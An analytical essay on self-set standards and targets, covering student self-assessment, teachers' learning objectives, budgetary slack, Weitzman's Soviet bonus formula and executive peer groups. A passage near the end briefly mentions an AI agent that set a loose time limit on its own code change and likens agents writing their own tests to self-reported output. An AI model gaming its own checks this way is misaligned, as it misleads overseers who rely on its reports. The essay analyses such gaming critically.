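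In *A Critical Review of Research on Student Self-Assessment*, Andrade (2019) examined 76 studies, most from 2013 to 2018, and urged researchers to concentrate on formative self-assessment. Andrade sees the purpose of self-assessment as feedback, which is almost pointless if the student has no opportunity to act on it.

### How closely students agree with their teachers

Suppose a teacher gives three students 5, 6 and 7 out of 10. If the students give themselves 7, 8 and 9, their ranking is correct but every mark is two points too high. If they give themselves 7, 6 and 5, the average is right but the ranking is reversed. Comparing the averages would reveal the inflated marks but not the reversed ranking, and a correlation would do the opposite.

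Falchikov and Boud (1989) drew this distinction between relative and absolute judgement in *Student self-assessment in higher education*, a meta-analysis of many earlier studies. They found that students' marks were closer to teachers' marks in advanced courses than in introductory ones, and in science than in other fields. Better-designed studies also found closer agreement, so some of the apparent inaccuracy in this literature may come from poor research methods.

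A more recent meta-analysis, *How Accurate Are Our Students?* (León, Panadero and García-Martínez, 2023), combined 160 articles covering 29,352 participants. Students overestimated their work by only about 0.2 standard deviations on average, but their marks were a much weaker guide to whose work was better. The relationship between students' and experts' marks was equivalent to a correlation of about 0.44. Students overestimated less when they received feedback, knew the subject well or had practised self-assessment. Results varied widely, and many of the articles left out important details of their methods.

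A student whose self-assessment differs from the teacher's grade is not always wrong. Andrade prefers the term "consistency" to "accuracy" because teachers' grades are also unreliable. Two teachers may give the same essay different marks, and the student's own mark may fall between them.

### When the self-mark counts

Tejeiro, Gómez-Vallecillo and colleagues (2012), in *Summative self-assessment in higher education*, studied 122 first-year student teachers at the University of Cádiz in Spain. One professor taught two groups by the same methods, but in different courses. Just before the final exam, every student proposed a mark for themselves from 0 to 10. The proposed mark counted for 5% of the final mark in a course on tutorship and family, but did not count in a course on educational psychology. The professor marked the exams and coursework before looking at the proposed marks.

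A student who claimed 10 instead of 7 would add 0.15 points to a final mark out of 10. The researchers expected this small stake to motivate students to judge themselves more carefully and so bring their marks closer to the professor's, but they found less agreement.

| | Self-mark did not count | Self-mark counted |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 62 | 60 |
| Average self-mark | 6.89 | 7.72 |
| Average mark from the professor | 6.78 | 7.44 |
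| Average overestimate | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Largest overestimate | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| Largest underestimate | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Correlation between the two marks | 0.33 | 0.10 |

In this experiment, students whose self-mark counted made larger errors in both directions. Their average overestimate of 0.28 points was not statistically significant, and Tejeiro and colleagues stress that they did not find a simple tendency to inflate marks. Andrade cites the experiment as showing that overestimation increased dramatically when the self-mark counted, but the figures don't clearly support this.

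Interviews with the ten students whose marks differed most from the professor's, all of whom were in the group with the stake, suggest why. Some who had overrated themselves said they wanted the highest possible mark, while others had found it hard to judge what they had learned or could not give a reason. Among those who had underrated themselves, some had felt stressed and some had not wanted to seem selfish. Their own professor interviewed them, which may have made them less willing to admit to inflating a mark.

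Even the loss of agreement is uncertain. With groups of this size, a gap as large as that between 0.33 and 0.10 would appear by chance nearly a fifth of the time if the stake had no effect. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the stake from that of the course. A larger stake might have produced clearer inflation, but Tejeiro and colleagues tested only one size of stake.

Other research is inconclusive on whether students inflate their own marks more when the marks count. Andrade found that summative self-marks generally disagreed with outside judgements, with some exceptions, and considers it so obvious that students will inflate marks that count that no more research is needed to prove it. León and colleagues, however, found that students overestimated themselves less when the assessment did not have a formative purpose, which is the opposite of what a simple account based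 on incentives would predict. But this finding comes from comparing different studies, and a summative self-mark does not necessarily affect a grade.

### Honest mistakes by weaker students

Students can overrate their work without trying to gain anything. A student who misunderstands the subject may give a wrong answer and then mark it correct because of the same misunderstanding, which is more likely among students who know less. Pinedo, Panadero and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the accuracy gap in self-assessment*, asked university students to explain why they had marked themselves inaccurately. Low achievers attributed their overestimates to optimism and overconfidence, while high achievers attributed their underestimates to pessimism about themselves.

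Part of the difference in how accurately weak and strong students appear to mark themselves is arithmetic. Suppose every student in a class proposes a mark of 7, whatever their work is worth. A student who deserves 5 will appear to overestimate by two points, and one who deserves 9 will appear to underestimate by two, though both are equally optimistic. The same effect occurs to a lesser degree whenever self-marks are only weakly correlated with teachers' marks.

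This affects one of the findings from Cádiz. Tejeiro and colleagues report that students with lower marks overestimated more, and that the relationship was stronger in the group with the stake (a correlation of 0.705, compared with 0.473). The spread of the marks and the weak correlation between self-marks and the professor's marks are enough to produce values of about 0.70 and 0.48, so the pattern adds no separate evidence that weaker students exaggerated to rescue their grades.

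Comparing groups with and without a stake is a better way to detect inflation, because honest overconfidence should affect both. In Cádiz, the group without a stake overestimated by 0.11 points on average, and the group with a stake by 0.28. The stake might explain the 0.17-point difference, but a difference that small could easily have arisen by chance.

Feedback, worked examples and clear criteria can help a student who misjudges their own work, but they do little to stop a student who knowingly claims too high a mark. In that case, a teacher has to check the mark or remove the reward for inflating it.

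### What students learn by marking their own work

The main argument for self-assessment is that it helps students learn. Philip Sadler, who directed science education research at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, and Eddie Good, a science teacher, tested this with 101 students in four middle-school classes. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Self-grading gets an 'A' from researchers*, the students learned to mark tests with written guidelines and debated their judgements in class. Although the tests included many open-ended questions, the students soon marked almost as accurately as their teacher. They were more accurate with their own tests than with their classmates', and only the lower-performing students tended to inflate their own scores.

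A week later, the students took the same test again without warning. Those who had marked their own tests improved greatly, whether they were strong or weak students, while those who had marked a classmate's did not improve significantly more than a control group that had marked nothing. Because the questions were the same, some of the gain may have come from remembering the answers. Sadler and Good (2006) recommended counting grades awarded by students only if the students had first learned to grade accurately.

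Andrade's review includes 25 studies of self-assessment and achievement. Of these, 20 clearly used formative self-assessment, and all 20 found a positive association with learning. In one meta-analysis of ten studies that Andrade cites, formative self-assessment improved the quality of students' writing by 0.62 standard deviations on average. In another, students who graded their own work scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on later tests, although 12 of the 44 individual results were negative.

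In Andrade's own experiments, school pupils read a model essay and helped write the criteria for a good one. They then underlined each criterion in a rubric with a coloured pencil and used the same colour to mark where their draft met it. If they found no such place, they wrote themselves a reminder for the final version. This procedure improved scores on every criterion the pupils assessed. Although the pupils helped write the criteria, they applied them to first drafts, where a lenient judgement would only have meant missing an improvement.

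### Teachers who set the targets they are rated on

Teacher evaluation in the United States comes closer to an agent writing its own tests. A *student learning objective* is a target that a teacher sets for a class, usually for one school year. An opinion article in HuffPost traces these objectives to Denver in 1999. According to the article, thousands of school districts came to use them after many states passed laws, from 2009 onwards, requiring or allowing districts to consider pupils' results when reviewing teachers.

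The details vary, but a typical process has six steps:

1. The teacher chooses what the pupils should learn, such as how to add fractions.
2. The teacher selects or writes an assessment and finds out what the pupils already know.
3. The teacher sets a target, such as a score of at least 70 out of 100 by May.
4. The principal or another reviewer approves the objective or sends it back.
5. The pupils take the assessment at the end of the year.
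6. The district rates or pays the teacher according to how many pupils reached the target.

In its guidebook, the Colorado school district PSD (2024) lets each teacher choose targets that suit their job, then calculates a rating from the percentage of pupils who meet them. The choice of target can affect the rating as much as the teaching does. The table shows an invented class of 25 pupils with the same final scores in every row.

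| Target score | Pupils who reach it | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23 | 92% |
| 60 | 18 | 72% |
| 70 | 10 | 40% |

A teacher who expects these results can more than double the rating by setting a target of 50 instead of 70, without making a false statement. The lower target is a weak measure, like the unit tests that every program passes.

There are good reasons to let teachers choose their own tests and goals. A music teacher may have no standard test, and a class with many pupils who are new to English may need a different goal from another class. The teacher knows what the pupils can already do. Setting a clear and ambitious goal may also help the teacher plan lessons, even if it doesn't affect pay.

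### What happened in Denver

Denver's school district and teachers' union began a four-year pilot in 1999. According to Denver Public Schools' *Pathway to Results*, teachers at the pilot schools wrote two objectives, which needed approval, and those who met them received extra pay. The Community Training and Assistance Center's *SLO Research from Denver and Charlotte*, which evaluated the pilot, reports that 89% to 93% of teachers met at least one objective.

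The share of objectives met could be lower than 89% to 93%, because a teacher with two objectives has a good chance of meeting at least one even if neither is easy. If success on one objective were independent of success on the other, a success rate of 67% to 74% per objective would be enough for 89% to 93% of teachers to meet at least one. The true rate could be higher, because a teacher with a strong class would probably meet both.

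Reviewers also rated the quality of the objectives, which rose steadily over the pilot and was higher among teachers who had taken part for longer. By the end, they rated 28% excellent, 44% adequate and the rest lower. The share of teachers who met an objective stayed between 89% and 93% throughout, so success was poor evidence that an objective was good. The high success rate does not prove that teachers set low targets either, since they may have taught well or become better at predicting what their pupils could do.

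The pilot compared its schools with a control group, which can help to show whether the scheme as a whole raised achievement, but not whether one teacher's target was harder than another's. To judge that, a district would have to compare the ratings with results on a test that the teachers did not choose. A weak relationship would still be hard to interpret, because the targets might have been too easy or the outside test might have covered different material.

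Denver kept the objectives in ProComp, the pay system that followed the pilot. CADRE (2014), an evaluation by a research centre at the University of Colorado Boulder, notes that teachers also specified the type of assessment. Confusion and mistrust were themes in its focus groups on the pay system. CADRE's *Examining the Use of SLOs to Evaluate Teachers* describes a tension between having teachers use the objectives to improve their lessons, as the district wanted, and counting the results towards pay and annual evaluations.

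Planning and pay call for different targets. An ambitious goal can be worthwhile for planning even if the class falls short, but a teacher who is paid for meeting targets, as employees in some firms are, loses money by missing one. If the teacher has a 60% chance of meeting an ambitious target and a 95% chance of meeting a modest one, choosing the modest target increases the expected bonus by more than half.

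### Checking the target, the test and the marking

A principal who must approve targets can catch an obviously low one. But teachers are well suited to set targets because they know their pupils, usually better than the principal does, and this makes it hard for anyone else to tell when a target is too low. Records from the previous year can help, where they exist.

A teacher with an approved target could still choose easy questions, underestimate what pupils knew at the start, or mark generously at the end. Each of these needs its own safeguard.

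| What the teacher controls | How it can raise the rating | Safeguard | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Setting it too low | Approval by the principal | The principal knows the class less well |
| Assessment | Choosing easy questions | A common assessment for all classes | It may not fit what the class needs to learn |
| Starting point | Understating what pupils know | Results from the previous year | Some subjects have none |
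| Marking | Accepting weak answers | Scoring by somebody else | It takes time and money |

A common assessment with outside scoring would remove most of the teacher's control over the result, but also much of the flexibility that justified the objectives. It would not prevent low targets, because a teacher could still set a target score that is easy to reach, even on a hard test. A district could instead keep the objectives for planning and base pay on other evidence, much as Tejeiro and colleagues recommend keeping self-assessment out of final marks. The district would then need another way to evaluate teachers whose subjects have no common test.

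## Self-set targets in firms and the contracts that keep them honest

Firms let people help set the targets that decide their pay, much as school districts do with teachers. In *management by objectives*, a practice that spread through large companies from the 1950s, a manager and a superior agree on goals for a period and later review the results against them. *Participative budgeting* gives managers a say in their own department's planned figures, such as sales, output or costs.

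A factory manager who expects to make 100 machines next year might tell head office to plan for 80. The difference of 20 is *budgetary slack*, the amount by which a target falls below what the manager expects to achieve. For costs, slack is the amount by which the target exceeds expected spending, so a manager who expects to spend 100 and asks for 120 also has slack of 20. If there is a bonus for meeting the target, slack makes the manager more likely to receive it.

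Head office cannot measure slack just by comparing the target with the result. A factory that planned for 80 and made 100 may have had a dishonest manager, a lucky year or a workforce that tried unusually hard. Slack depends on what the manager expected, which only the manager knows.

### Evidence that managers build slack

*The impact of people on budgets* (Schiff and Lewin, 2019; first published in 1970) is an early account of budget slack, which managers create by understating what they expect to achieve so that their budgets are easy to meet.

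Slack is easier to measure in laboratory experiments, because the researcher can find out what participants are able to do before asking them for a budget. In 1985, Young had participants set their own budgets. This and later experiments tested whether people build more slack when they dislike risk, when they know more than their superior about their own ability, and when the pay scheme rewards it. The results generally support these predictions, but participants often take less slack than would earn them the most money.

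Conscience may be one reason. Hobson, Mellon and Stevens (2011), in *Determinants of Moral Judgments Regarding Budgetary Slack*, asked participants for their moral views at the end of a budgeting experiment that had presented truthful budgets as the expected behaviour. Participants whose pay scheme encouraged slack built some and then judged it unethical, so disapproval evidently did not stop them.

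### Why firms let workers choose their own goals

A manager who knows the work can often judge what is achievable better than head office can. *Self-Chosen Goals* argues that an employer who does not know each worker's ability may be unable to calculate a goal that is challenging but within reach. It proposes letting workers choose their own production goals and, with them, the size of their bonuses.

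Goals can also make people work harder. The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham found that people generally perform better with specific, difficult goals than with easy goals or being told to do their best, provided they are committed to the goal and able to reach it. People who set their own goals may be more committed to them, but may also choose easy ones.

Goerg and Kube (2013), in *Goals (th)at Work?*, tested both effects in a real job. They hired 105 people to find books in a large German research library that was reorganising its shelves. Each person worked alone for three hours and received a fixed €22 plus a payment that depended on performance. Some workers earned 10 cents for every book. Others earned the same rate but also stated a personal goal, which had no effect on their pay. A third group chose a goal and earned 10 cents for each book in the goal, but only if they reached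 it. A worker who set a goal of 110 would earn an extra €11 for finding 115 books and nothing extra for finding 105. The remaining workers were paid the same way as the third group, but the employer set their goals.

| Payment | Workers | Average goal | Average books found | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per book, no goal | 25 | none | 102 | – |
| Per book, with a self-chosen goal | 25 | 144 | 117 | 32% |
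| Only for reaching a self-chosen goal | 25 | 102 | 116 | 64% |
| Only for reaching the employer's goal of 100 | 15 | 100 | 112 | 80% |
| Only for reaching the employer's goal of 50 | 15 | 50 | 92 | 100% |

Workers who chose a goal found about 14% more books than those without one, whether or not the goal affected their pay. An easy goal set by the employer seems to have reduced output. The groups were small, and if goals had no effect, differences this large from the first row would arise by chance 2% to 9% of the time.

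Money had a clearer effect on the goals themselves. The average goal was 42 books lower when pay depended on reaching it, and a difference that large would hardly ever arise by chance. These lower goals may have been honest forecasts rather than slack. Goerg and Kube had timed every worker on a trial search, and the paid goals were on average 17 books higher than a simple projection from the trial. Workers also got faster with practice, which could explain why those with paid goals found 14 more books than they had promised. The unpaid goals were 57 books above the projection, and most workers who set them fell short.

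Workers paid only for reaching their goal also slowed down once they reached it, because further books earned them nothing. Workers who earned 10 cents for every book kept up their pace.

Other experiments support the idea that goals help people commit themselves, with some exceptions. Kaiser and Koch found that people set higher goals a few days before a task than at its start, and did more work when they had set the goal in advance. In the laboratory test of *Self-Chosen Goals*, men worked harder when they chose their own goals and bonuses than when they were paid for each unit, but women did worse. The women seem to have set their goals too low, because they were less likely to raise them as their performance improved. A worker can therefore choose a low target without trying to mislead anyone.

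### A bonus that rewards an honest target

A firm can use the manager's private knowledge and still discourage slack by changing how the bonus depends on the target. Martin Weitzman's *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976) analysed a formula that the Soviet Union introduced for state enterprises in 1971. Under the earlier system, an enterprise gained by persuading planners that it could produce little, because a lower target made the bonus easier to earn.

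Under the new scheme, planners first gave the enterprise a provisional target and a bonus for meeting it. The enterprise could then choose a higher or lower target, and the planned bonus rose or fell with it at a fixed rate. At the end of the period, it received extra money for each unit above its chosen target and lost money for each unit below.

Suppose the provisional target is 80 with a bonus of 160, and each unit added to the target adds 2 to the bonus. The planned bonus for a target T is then 2T. Each unit produced above T earns 1, and each unit short of T costs 4. If y is the actual output, the bonus is

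- 2T + (y − T) when y is at least T;
- 2T − 4(T − y) when y is below T.

An enterprise that is certain to produce 100 units earns the most by saying so:

| Target | Planned bonus | Adjustment | Final bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | +20 for 20 extra units | 180 |
| 100 | 200 | none | 200 |
| 120 | 240 | −80 for 20 missing units | 160 |

The enterprise earns 2 for each unit it promised in advance and delivered, but only 1 for each unit it produced without promising, so it loses money by hiding capacity. If it promises a unit and fails to deliver it, it gains 2 for the promise and then loses 4, a net loss of 2.

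In Weitzman's notation, α is the rate for extra units, β the rate for the target and γ the penalty, and the scheme works only if α < β < γ. If extra units earned 3 instead of 1, a target of 80 would bring in 160 + 60 = 220, so the enterprise would understate its capacity. If the penalty were 1 instead of 4, a target of 120 would bring in 240 − 20 = 220, so the enterprise would overstate its capacity. The Soviet rules required α to be at least 30% below β, and γ to be at least 30% above it.

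### Choosing a target when output is uncertain

An enterprise rarely knows its output in advance when it decides whether to raise its target by one unit. If output is high enough to meet the higher target, the enterprise earns 2 more for the target but loses a bonus of 1 for exceeding the old one, a net gain of 1. If output falls short, it still earns the extra 2 but pays 4 more in penalties, a net loss of 2. Raising the target is therefore worthwhile as long as success is more than twice as likely as failure. The best target is the one that the enterprise has a one-in-three chance of missing.

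In Weitzman's general formula, the probability of meeting the best target is

(γ − β)/(γ − α),

which here is (4 − 2)/(4 − 1), or two thirds. Planners can change the rates to get a more cautious or more ambitious target. With rates of 1, 2 and 3, for instance, the enterprise would do best to name its median output, which it has an even chance of reaching.

The next table compares this contract with two simpler bonuses, for an enterprise whose output is equally likely to be anything from 70 to 130. One bonus pays a fixed 200 for meeting the target. The other pays 2T, like the library scheme in which pay depended on the goal. Neither pays anything if the enterprise misses the target.

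| Target | Chance of meeting it | Weitzman's contract | Fixed 200 if met | 2T if met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 100% | 170 | 200 | 140 |
| 80 | 83% | 177.5 | 167 | 133 |
| 90 | 67% | 180 | 133 | 120 |
| 100 | 50% | 177.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 110 | 33% | 170 | 67 | 73 |

Under either simple bonus, the enterprise does best by setting a target of 70, its lowest possible output. The fixed bonus would pay just as much for a target of 10. The 2T bonus gives the enterprise a reason to go up to 70, and an enterprise that was certain of its output would honestly name it as the target. But when output is uncertain, a near miss forfeits the whole bonus, so the enterprise chooses a target it is sure to meet. Weitzman's contract deducts money only for the missing units, so the enterprise can risk a target of 90.

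Even this target is 10 units below the average output of 100, so it contains some slack by the definition above. Anyone who knows the three rates can still interpret it, because it marks a known point in the enterprise's own forecast. If the enterprise dislikes risk, it will choose a still more cautious target, and planners who do not know how strongly it dislikes risk can say only that the chance of meeting it is at least two thirds.

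The calculation also changes if the workers can make up a missing unit through extra effort that they count as a loss of 3. They will make that effort to avoid the penalty of 4, so 3 replaces 4 in the formula. The best target rises to the median output under ordinary effort, and the enterprise always delivers at least that much. Head office then gets a target that is both more ambitious and more reliable.

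Weitzman proposed setting β to the economic value of a unit promised in advance, α to the value of an unexpected unit, and γ to the cost of an unexpected shortage. A shortage of a basic material can stop work in many other factories, so the penalty for one should be high. He found no sign that Soviet planners had analysed the rates this way. Some enterprises reportedly had trouble understanding the scheme, and planners were unsure how strictly to apply it when circumstances changed. Weitzman thought it a clever innovation but reserved judgement until there was evidence of how it worked in practice.

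Weitzman also suggested using his formula for government contracts in which the builder shares the final cost, such as one for an experimental nuclear reactor. A builder that pays part of any overrun has a reason to start with a high estimate. Under the formula, with cost in place of output, the builder would gain by giving its best estimate.

### What the contract takes for granted

The formula makes it profitable to tell the truth about the target, but it works only if somebody else measures the output. If the enterprise in the example could report its own output unchecked, it could set a target of 130, make 100 units, claim 130 and collect 260. It could earn even more by exaggerating both figures further.

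Weitzman's analysis also assumes that the enterprise's inputs and mix of products stay the same. Without that assumption, a factory that promises 100 machines might meet its target by making simpler ones. The analysis covers a single period, so it leaves out managers who hold back because a good year may raise their next provisional target.

These assumptions limit the contract's use for an AI agent. It could be useful where the agent chooses only a level, such as the running time it expects its code to achieve, and software outside its control measures the result. For example, the agent that set a loose time limit for its change to Cal.com would have lost reward under such a contract. But if an agent writes its own tests, a bonus based on the number passed would be like a bonus based on the factory's own count of its machines.

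### Choosing the companies to be compared with

A standard can also be based on other people's results. Boards of large American companies commonly set a chief executive's pay by looking at what a group of *peer companies* pay theirs. A board committee chooses the group, often with advice from consultants, and executives typically review and comment on the list. The chief executive therefore has some influence over the comparison but doesn't control it.

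Suppose five peers pay their chief executives $4 million, $5 million, $6 million, $7 million and $8 million, and the board aims for the median, $6 million. Replacing the lowest-paying company with one that pays $9 million raises the median to $7 million, even though every figure is still accurate.

Richard Grasso's $187 million pay package as chairman of the New York Stock Exchange caused an outcry. The peer group the exchange used to set his pay included financial companies many times its size but no other stock exchange. This choice may have been justified, because executives did move between the exchange and large financial companies.

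In 2006, American regulators began requiring companies to name their peers, which let researchers study how companies chose them. Faulkender and Yang (2010), in *Inside the black box*, examined 657 companies, whose peer groups averaged 18 members. As expected, companies mostly chose peers in the same industry and of similar size. To see whether pay also influenced the choice, the researchers matched each chosen peer with a company that had been about equally likely to be chosen, judging by industry, size, prominence, the chief executive's role and whether executives had moved between the companies.

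At the median company, the chosen peers paid their chief executives $470,480 more than the matched companies did, a gap of 10.7%. At 35% of companies, the chosen peers paid less. The gap was much larger for groups of 16 peers or fewer ($859,860) than for larger groups ($162,490), perhaps because a long list of highly paid peers is harder to justify. It was also larger where directors sat on more outside boards and so had less time for oversight. The choice of peers appears to matter for pay, since a chief executive's own pay was about 0.58% higher when the peer group's median pay was 1% higher, after allowing for size, performance and other factors.

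The same pattern could arise without any manipulation. A board with an unusually able chief executive might choose highly paid peers because those are the companies that would try to hire that person away. Albuquerque, De Franco and Verdi (2012), in *Peer Choice in CEO Compensation*, tested this explanation with a larger sample. They estimated how much of the pay gap was associated with signs of talent, such as past performance, the size of companies the executive had run and mentions in the business press. They made a similar estimate for signs of weak oversight, such as board structure and takeover defences.

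The part associated with talent had between two and almost ten times as much effect on pay as the self-serving part. In one comparison, an increase of one standard deviation in the talent part was associated with up to $1,811,000 more pay, while the same increase in the self-serving part was associated with $184,000 more. The talent part also predicted better later company performance, which suggests that it measured something real.

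This evidence suggests that self-dealing does not explain the whole gap, but it does not show how much self-dealing does explain. Talent and self-interest cannot be observed directly, and some signs of them are ambiguous. An executive who has run large companies and often appears in the press may be more talented, more powerful with the board, or both. Albuquerque and colleagues also found that the gap had grown over time, so requiring companies to name their peers did not eliminate it.

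### Taking the target out of the pay formula

In *Corporate budgeting is broken – Let's fix it* (2001), the economist Michael Jensen proposed a simpler remedy for slack. He argued that firms should stop tying pay to budget targets and instead pay for results at a constant rate, whatever the target. If a factory manager earns $2 for every machine, making 100 machines earns $200 whether the target was 80, 100 or 120. The manager gains nothing from a low target and has no reason to slow down after reaching it. Advice on management by objectives often similarly recommends that firms use objectives for planning and discussion and decide bonuses on other grounds.

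Weitzman had already considered doing without targets and objected that planners need to know in advance roughly what each enterprise will produce. When one factory makes parts for another, a shortage can be disastrous and extra parts are practically worthless. Straight-line pay gives the manager no reason either to lie about future output or to forecast it carefully. A manager may have other motives for submitting a misleading budget. For example, a department that overstates its costs can receive more money to spend, even if nobody's bonus depends on the figure.

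In the library experiment, the workers who earned 10 cents per book and stated an unpaid goal were on almost exactly the terms that Jensen recommends. They found as many books as the workers whose pay depended on their goals, so they seem to have been just as motivated without money tied to the goal. But their goals were on average 27 books too high, while the paid goals were 14 too low. Either scheme would have suited a librarian who wanted as many books found as possible, but both would have misled one who had to order the right number of trolleys. Weitzman's contract might have produced more accurate goals, but Goerg and Kube did not test it.
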